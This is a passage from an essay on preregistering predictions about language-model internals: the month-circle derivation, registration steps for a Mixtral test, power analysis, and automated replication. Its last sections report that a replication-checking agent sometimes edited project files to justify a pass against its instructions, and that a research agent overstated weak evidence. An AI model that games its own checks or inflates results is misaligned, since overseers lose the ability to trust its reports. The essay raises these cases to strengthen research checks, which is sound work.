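An attention pattern can predict a model's rule without causing it if something earlier in training produces both. A forecaster could register the pattern as a predictor, test it on a thousand new models and be right nearly every time, yet be wrong about how those models work. More blind predictions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake but an intervention would, so Bugaud's second stage is necessary even after an AUROC of 0.97.

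The distinction is easy to lose when others cite the result. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among several that "confirmed a link between the mechanism and its associated behavior". A link exists, but the attention pattern wasn't the mechanism in the models where ablation made no difference.

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which of 50 trained models will fail on unusual inputs, because any reliable sign will do. It matters when they act on the sign, for example by editing the attention heads to change how the model generalises.

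### Extrapolating from models or deriving from training

Researchers make most forecasts about new models by measuring a property in several older ones, fitting a trend and extending it. This can work well as long as the new model resembles the old ones, but researchers can't tell from the trend alone where it will stop holding. For instance, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to small models predicts that Pythia would form induction heads after less than half the number of tokens it actually took.

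Biderman and colleagues want researchers to derive predictions from the training process. One of their examples is an orchid from Madagascar that Darwin encountered in 1862, with nectar at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. Darwin reasoned that some insect had to pollinate it and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Biologists found the moth more than forty years later. Darwin based his prediction on the conditions that would have shaped the moth, not on a trend measured in other moths. For a neural network, those conditions are its data, architecture and training method.

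They describe three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends (ideally before it begins), correcting a training run that is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. They add that none of these is the same as understanding, since a researcher could fit a curve to past runs and predict well without knowing the cause.

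The developers of Pythia hypothesised that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments suggested that the order made no difference, but later studies with better methods supported the hypothesis. Biderman and colleagues present this example as science working properly. It may be, but the history would look the same if researchers had kept refining the method until the expected result appeared. The later confirmation is convincing only to the extent that the researchers had reasons for their methods that didn't depend on the answer.

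Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic that predictions can come from first principles. They point out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every training step. The difficulty is that these parts interact in complicated ways. The group expects a theory it calls learning mechanics, which would relate to interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology.

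Such a theory may not predict circuits. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe mostly coarse averages and to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. These include some of the networks that interpretability researchers understand best. The theory seems better suited to predicting when a kind of structure forms, or what overall shape a representation takes, than to predicting which attention heads will perform a given function.

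### The circle of months

One derivation of this kind already covers representations inside language models. Researchers had noticed that models represent the months as points around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle by how often pairs of months appear together in text. To a good approximation, that frequency depends only on how far apart the months are, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August.

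In a simplified version, a 12-by-12 table holds a score for how strongly each pair of months is associated. If the score depends only on the distance around the year, the main directions of the table (its eigenvectors) are always waves. When nearby months have the highest scores and the scores fall smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, apart from a constant. A word-embedding model that keeps the strongest directions then gives month *j* the coordinates

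$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

up to an overall scale, which are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. The next waves go round twice as fast. Adding one of them as a third coordinate bends the circle up and down twice, like the rim of a Pringle.

Karkada and colleagues prove results of this kind for word embeddings and find that the predicted shapes match those in large language models. The shapes remain even when the researchers remove every sentence in which two months appear together, because a hidden variable such as the time of year also affects which other words appear near each month.

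The circle was already known, so the theory did not predict it in advance. But the derivation uses statistics of text rather than measurements of a model's activations, so on Worrall's view the circle still supports the theory. A forecaster could easily go further by calculating the statistics of a new model's training text, registering the expected shape for a family of words that nobody has plotted, and then checking it against the model's activations.

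The argument applies to words only if they have this kind of regularity. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends it to chords in Bach and objects in the night sky, and acknowledges that many families of words have no such symmetry. The theorems are also about word embeddings, so applying them to a language model's activations relies on the observation that the two look alike.

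The shape also doesn't determine the algorithm. Someone could correctly derive that Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle and then wrongly conclude that it adds months by rotating around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses base-10 addition. The data alone don't determine what a network represents, either. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers and recurrent networks trained on random walks over a grid. Both reached the best possible loss, but only the transformers worked out the state of the grid in a separate early stage. A prediction based on the data alone would therefore have been wrong for one of the two architectures.

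### Registered predictions from data and theory

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) used training data to predict whether a model would keep a rule it had learned, and preregistered each prediction before reading the data it concerned. Their small language model learned early in training to match pronouns to names, continuing "Sue cried because" with "she". When trained on web text, it later went back to "he", the more common pronoun, although the text still contained examples of the rule. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough.

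All four predictions about the main set of runs were correct. The pronoun rule survived in all nine runs on simple children's stories, where support for it is common, and in none of the runs on web text. When the researchers changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in the stories, the rule weakened as predicted and finally disappeared. But adding support to the web text did not bring the rule back, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

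They also predicted that smaller Pythia models would lose the rule more completely. The rank correlation across five sizes was 0.894, the value produced when the two smallest models fall in the predicted order and the other three tie. Random ordering would produce that pattern one time in 20. Their predictions of exact amounts were less successful, and one missed by 0.008.

These predictions concern behaviour much more than internals. Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that what they call a mechanism metric, the average of log *p*(she) − log *p*(he), would cross zero when the model stopped following the rule. But the model follows the rule when it gives "she" a higher probability than "he", so the metric was almost bound to cross zero at about that point. They also traced the behaviour in the surviving models to a single attention head in the last layer, but they found this by exploring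 and had not registered it as a prediction.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) registered predictions about representations. They proved theorems about two simple kinds of model, then tested the theorems on thousands of training runs. One theorem concerns models that learn to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. It implies that two such models trained with different objectives will place the same inputs closer together, but by different amounts. This resembles what You and colleagues found when they compared vision and language models.

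The registered tests confirmed the main predictions in the simple models. In trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, the results contradicted several of those predictions. These failures show that researchers can't yet apply the conclusions to ordinary models, but they don't refute the theorems, which never covered such networks. Still, unlike a fitted trend, a derivation comes with stated assumptions, so a forecaster can check whether a new model meets them before making a prediction.

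Even a complete theory of training might not be enough to predict what a particular network contains. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that a claim about mechanism can be true of some networks and false of others trained with the same recipe. Whether the claim is true of a single network can also change and change back during training while the network's accuracy stays the same. For claims like these, a forecaster can derive from the recipe at most the share of runs in which the claim will be true, and testing that forecast takes many networks.

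## How to preregister a prediction about a new model

Xu's hypothesis about mixture-of-experts models makes a good worked example, because it is risky and Xu hasn't tested it. It comes from one model, OLMoE, and holds that such models rely mainly on previous-token heads to compare years, continue a series and bind variables. To preregister it for another model, a forecaster has to:

1. State the scope of the claim.
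2. Name the test models, or give a rule for choosing them.
3. Define what has to match between the old model and the new one.
4. Fix the measurement code and its settings.
5. Fix the null and the pass mark.
6. Describe the results that would count against the claim.
7. Deposit the plan in a dated record.
8. Report every outcome, including any test that didn't take place.

### Which model to test

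Xu suggests Mixtral 8x7B as a test. Mixtral uses far more parameters per token than OLMoE, so the registration has to make clear that the claim covers it, for example by limiting the scope to models that use up to 15 billion parameters per token.

Mixtral's weights have been public since December 2023, so outsiders must take the forecaster's word that nobody on the team has looked inside the model. Making the prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet avoids this problem. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* adapts AsPredicted's registration form for this purpose. When the form asks whether any data exist, the researcher can answer no, because the model that will produce them hasn't come out. The researcher also writes a rule precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a given release qualifies, and says what happens if the model fails basic checks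 or belongs to a new family. In that study, the rule selected Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration. Someone who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited about two weeks on average for a qualifying model, though open-weight mixture-of-experts models probably appear less often.

If the model already exists, the forecaster should search for earlier work on its internals and list any they find. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public catalogue of interpretability papers, tools and replications that can help with the search. Volunteers are still filling it in, so relevant work may exist even if the catalogue doesn't list any.

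### What to measure

Head numbers don't carry over between models, so the registration has to define the heads by what they do. Trott scored previous-token heads both by their average attention to the previous token and by the ratio of that attention to each token's attention to itself. The two scores correlated at 0.68 or more in every model, but the choice of score could still change which heads are selected, so the forecaster has to choose one in advance.

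Group size matters too. Xu's eight previous-token heads were about 3 percent of the 256 heads in OLMoE. The same share of Mixtral's 1,024 heads is 32, so a fair comparison needs 32 heads in each group.

Before depositing the plan, the forecaster can run the code on OLMoE as often as needed to check that it reproduces the original result. Once the plan is deposited, the settings stay fixed. For example, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* repeated part of its Qwen2.5 analysis on four models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B. It used the same 85 percent threshold for choosing heads and again removed random heads as a control, and the results mostly held. Depositing such a plan beforehand would make the replication a blind prediction.

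Fixing the settings in advance can make a prediction fail when other settings would have let it succeed. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the researchers registered layers 55 and 58 of Gemma-3-27B as the places where the model decides between a plus and a minus sign. The held-out data then pointed to layers 58 and 60. They still scored the registered layers, and recorded near-misses for four of the five predictions that had a pass mark. However, the paper's main text says layers 58 and 60 were the pair frozen on the earlier data, which contradicts the appendix. Readers can notice this only because the registration names the layers.

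### The null and the pass mark

Removing almost any heads from an early layer can damage a model, so the null has to use random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Xu drew ten random sets. With the p-value formula that Méloux and colleagues use for randomised networks, ten sets can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the chosen heads do more damage than all ten. With 199 sets, the chosen heads reach 0.05 if they do more damage than 190 of the sets.

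The claim is that previous-token heads matter *most*, so showing that they matter more than random heads isn't enough. The registration also compares them with heads chosen for the task.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Open-weight language models that send each token through only some of their experts and use at most 15 billion parameters per token |
| Test model | Mixtral 8x7B, base version. Nobody on the team has measured its attention heads. A list of published work on them is attached |
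| Prediction | Previous-token heads matter more than task-specific heads for continuing a series and for variable binding. On IOI, heads that attend to the subject matter more than previous-token heads |
| Choice of heads | The 32 heads that pay the largest average share of their attention to the previous token on the deposited texts, and for each task the 32 that attend most from the last token to the word named in the code. A head that qualifies for both groups joins neither, and the next in line replaces it |
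| Measurement | 500 deposited prompts per task. Replace the outputs of a group of heads with their averages, and record how far the logit gap between the right answer and a listed wrong answer falls |
| Null | 199 sets of 32 other heads, with the same number from each layer |
| Pass | For the series and for variable binding, removing the previous-token heads does more damage than at least 190 random sets and at least 1.5 times as much as removing the task-specific heads. On IOI, removing the subject-attending heads does more damage than removing the previous-token heads. All of this must hold |
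| Fail | Any other result on tasks the model can do |
| Untested | No task fails, but on at least one the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one on fewer than 80 percent of prompts |

This registration leaves out the comparison of years because OLMoE would probably fail it when measured by logits. A claim that fails in the model it came from should be narrowed before anyone tests it elsewhere. The factor of 1.5 is a judgement, and another forecaster might reasonably choose 1.2 or 2. Because the registration lists the tasks, the forecaster can't explain a failure later by saying that the task called for a different attention pattern.

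### Depositing the plan and reporting the results

Many researchers record their plans as commits in a code repository. Whoever makes a commit can set its date, and outsiders can't see a private repository. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the freeze time of its plan to the second, but acknowledges that only a private repository records it. It also prints the plan's hash, a string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. A reader can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is the right one, but the hash doesn't show when the researchers wrote it, whereas a public registry records the date independently.

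Even a public repository may not show whether a prediction was written before its results. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), two predictions marked as correct first appear in the same commit as their results, and the paper acknowledges that the repository can't show which came first. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, marks the time of one of its plans as unverified. Software can enforce the order within a project. The code for *Readable Is Not Steerable* would not open a sealed test set unless the researchers had committed the plan and left it unmodified.

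The plan should also state what the forecaster has already seen. Shi and colleagues call a prediction frozen if they calculated it from features of individual models before computing any score that compared the new models with others. This standard is less strict than a ban on looking inside the models, but it is clear. They have published most of their frozen files and are withholding ten for now.

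Li and Sreedhar label results as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention fails a validity check, and they never count it as a pass or a failure. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* lists the experiments the researchers didn't run and gives reasons. They skipped some because earlier results seemed to settle the question, stopped some lines of work after a null result, and admit that one missing experiment has no substitute.

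### How many models to test

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a false claim passes on a new model 30 percent of the time and a true one 90 percent. If each model passes independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least four passes in five is

$$5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

This is about 3 percent for a false claim and 92 percent for a true one. Other rules strike a different balance.

| Passes required | False claim succeeds | True claim succeeds |
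|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

If a claim starts with a 0.2 probability of being true, meeting the four-in-five rule raises that probability to 0.88, compared with 0.43 after a single pass. Requiring five passes out of five would reject a true claim about 40% of the time.

For the Mixtral registration, 90 percent is optimistic because the results on all three tasks must match the prediction. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of matching, a true claim would pass on one model only 73 percent of the time and meet the four-in-five rule only 59 percent of the time. A forecaster who sees this in advance can add models or loosen the rule. Bugaud uses this kind of power analysis to derive sample sizes for each stage of predict, intervene and validate, and provides a checklist and a Python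 package.

The 30 percent is invented, but *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* offers a rough comparison. The researchers took prompts and settings that had made one model support a false conclusion and tried them on the next model released. The false result carried over in 18 of 67 cases, or 27 percent, partly because the pass mark was lenient. In one of the two tasks, a model guessing at random on 100 items would have reached the required 53 percent about 31 percent of the time. These tests concern outputs, so the rate for claims about internals could be quite different.

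### Five models from one family

The figure of 3 percent assumes that each model is an independent test. Models from one family share a design and usually most of their training data, so a false claim that passes on one by chance is likely to pass on the others for the same reason. If all five models give the same result with probability *r* and otherwise behave independently, the chance that a false claim meets the four-in-five rule is 0.3*r* + 0.031(1 − *r*).

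| *r* | False claim succeeds | True claim succeeds | Probability of the claim after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 92% | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 91% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 91% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 0.43 |

Dependence between the models hardly changes the results for a true claim, so the forecaster won't notice anything wrong. But at *r* = 0.5 a false claim succeeds more than five times as often as it would with independent models, and at *r* = 1 the five models provide only as much evidence as one.

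*The price of knowing how a network computes* describes a case where models trained from different seeds agree with one another better than with an outside model. The researchers took five copies of GPT-2 small that a Stanford project had trained from different seeds and looked for the smallest set of attention heads that accounts for each model's choice of name on IOI. At the looser threshold, two heads were enough in every copy, and exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs qualified in each. At the stricter threshold, the copies needed two or three heads, while OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture, needed four from the researchers' shortlist. A prediction of "at most three heads" at the stricter threshold would have passed on all five Stanford copies and then probably failed on OpenAI's model.

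For the mixture-of-experts claim, the forecaster could take the first qualifying model from each of five developers, though even those models wouldn't be fully independent.

### How registrations go wrong

A forecaster can follow every step and still register a prediction that can't fail. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* marks each prediction in its registry by whether the data could have contradicted it or the outcome followed from the definitions. Forecasters should ask this before depositing a plan, and also ask whether any competent network would satisfy the prediction. A prediction that some heads in Mixtral attend to the previous token is almost certain to succeed, and a prediction that removing 32 of them will make the model worse is only slightly less certain.

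Vague rules for failure are harder to spot. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, splits 37 predictions into 83 parts. Thirty-two parts met their pass marks, 18 met the written condition for failure, and another 28 fell between the two. The paper reports all of this, but someone determined to save a theory could call those 28 inconclusive. It is simpler to treat everything short of the pass mark as a failure, provided the model can do the task.

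"Near-miss" verdicts cause a similar problem. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Phi-4 and Mistral-Small both passed the same prediction on determinants and narrowly missed it on integrals. The plan for Phi-4 pooled the two tasks, so its result counts as confirmed, while Mistral-Small's counts as a near-miss. Both verdicts follow rules set in advance, but the headline figure of 23 passes in 29 depends partly on such differences between plans.

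Finally, a researcher can register many claims and publish only the successes. If someone tests 20 false claims under the four-in-five rule, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 percent. If the plans are private, nobody would know about the other 19, so readers need a public list of everything the researcher registered, including the failures.

### Exploratory work

Researchers can explore freely on one set of data, write down what they found, and test it on another. This makes preregistration possible even though, as some researchers object, interpretability is mostly exploration and nobody can register a discovery in advance.

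Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, does this for automatic descriptions of SAE features. To score a description, a language model reads it alongside texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit. Chen noticed that texts where the feature is active tended to have fewer marks than the others. On features from GPT-2 small, a rule that used only the number of marks, and not the description, scored 0.905, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing.

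Chen found this rule after seeing the data, so the score could have been partly luck. Chen then froze the rule, registered a test and ran it on 500 other features. The rule scored 0.902 and the language models 0.844. On Gemma, the first result was too uncertain to interpret. Chen found only one further run to test it on, so the paper still labels that result exploratory.

An appendix lists the registered tests with their decision rules and outcomes. One examined a different flaw, the cropping of stored texts around a feature's strongest activation. Chen found that cropping affected the scores, but the test didn't show that it changed how the features rank. Chen did not run another registered test, which would have used a newer language model. The appendix also lists deviations from the plans and unregistered analyses, and the paper marks exploratory results with a dagger. Readers can't yet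 check the registration dates, because Chen plans to release the registration file with the code. The 500 new features come from the same SAE on the same model, so the blind test covers new features but not a new model.

### Finding enough models

Few developers release several seeds of a model or snapshots from its training. Trott replies that the problem is even worse, because developers build models for their own research or commercial reasons, so existing models aren't a representative sample of possible ones. But a question doesn't become less important because it is hard to study, and researchers do have some options. Pythia provides seeds and snapshots, and OLMo 2 is another open family. Many questions, such as where a circuit sits or what it connects to, need only finished models.

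Pythia suits claims about seeds, size and timing, but researchers have studied it so heavily that few of its models remain unexamined. OLMo is more useful for claims about training data or later stages of training, because its developers publish those too. Neither is enough to test a claim about mixture-of-experts models in general, which requires models from a range of developers.

Researchers can also train their own test models if small ones will do. Li and Sreedhar set aside three seeds, trained models from them with the usual settings, and have never evaluated or plotted those models. They have already registered the predictions they will test on them. A large developer could do the same by training a model from one extra seed and releasing it only after forecasters had deposited their plans.

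Someone other than the forecaster can also run the test. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers judged proposals before the experiments took place. A competition can go further by hiding the test. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which entrants use a model's internals to judge whether it would still solve a mathematics problem after small changes. Entrants submit code, which the organisers run offline on 30 unpublished problems. But every type of model in the hidden test also appears in the public data, so the competition tests predictions only on new problems. If the organisers also held back one model, the competition would be a blind test of claims about new models.

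### Automated replication

AI agents could make all of this much less work. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Zach Goldfine that lets someone ask a coding agent to replicate a named paper on a named model and submit the result to a shared collection. Its first draft replication covers Anthropic's emotion vectors in six open models.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks interpretability research by running the project's code. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI research agents and 10 by people. More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results. In one replication of the IOI circuit, a research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though its circuit retained −4.2 percent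 of the model's performance.

These rates are harsh because a project failed a check if any of three runs found a problem, and because the checks included redundant code, on which the agent and the human experts usually disagreed. Overall, the agent and the experts agreed more than 80 percent of the time. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, and 51 that they missed. The agent usually took less than half an hour to check a project by a research agent and about an hour to check one by people, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

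The agent's check on new models is much weaker. A finding passes if the agent can confirm it with at least one example in a new model, and the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. If a false claim has a 30 percent chance of passing a single attempt, it has a 66 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. Sometimes the agent only checked something as general as whether early layers play a similar role in the new model, which the experts considered insufficient. None of the 20 projects by research agents failed the generalisation checks.

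The agent also tended to pass work when the instructions were unclear. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. A registration removes much of this freedom because it fixes the model, code, null and pass mark in advance. The agent should run the deposited code without permission to change it, and a separate program should compare the result with the pass mark.

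Agents can also remember published answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the numbers of individual heads. An agent that reports finding those heads may only have recalled them. It can't recall published answers about a model released after its own training, so blind tests on new models are also a better test of whether agents can do interpretability.

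Trott considers whether automation might make general claims unnecessary, since researchers could analyse each new model as it appears. He answers that they would still need a theory of which models are alike and in what ways, if only to make sense of so many separate results.
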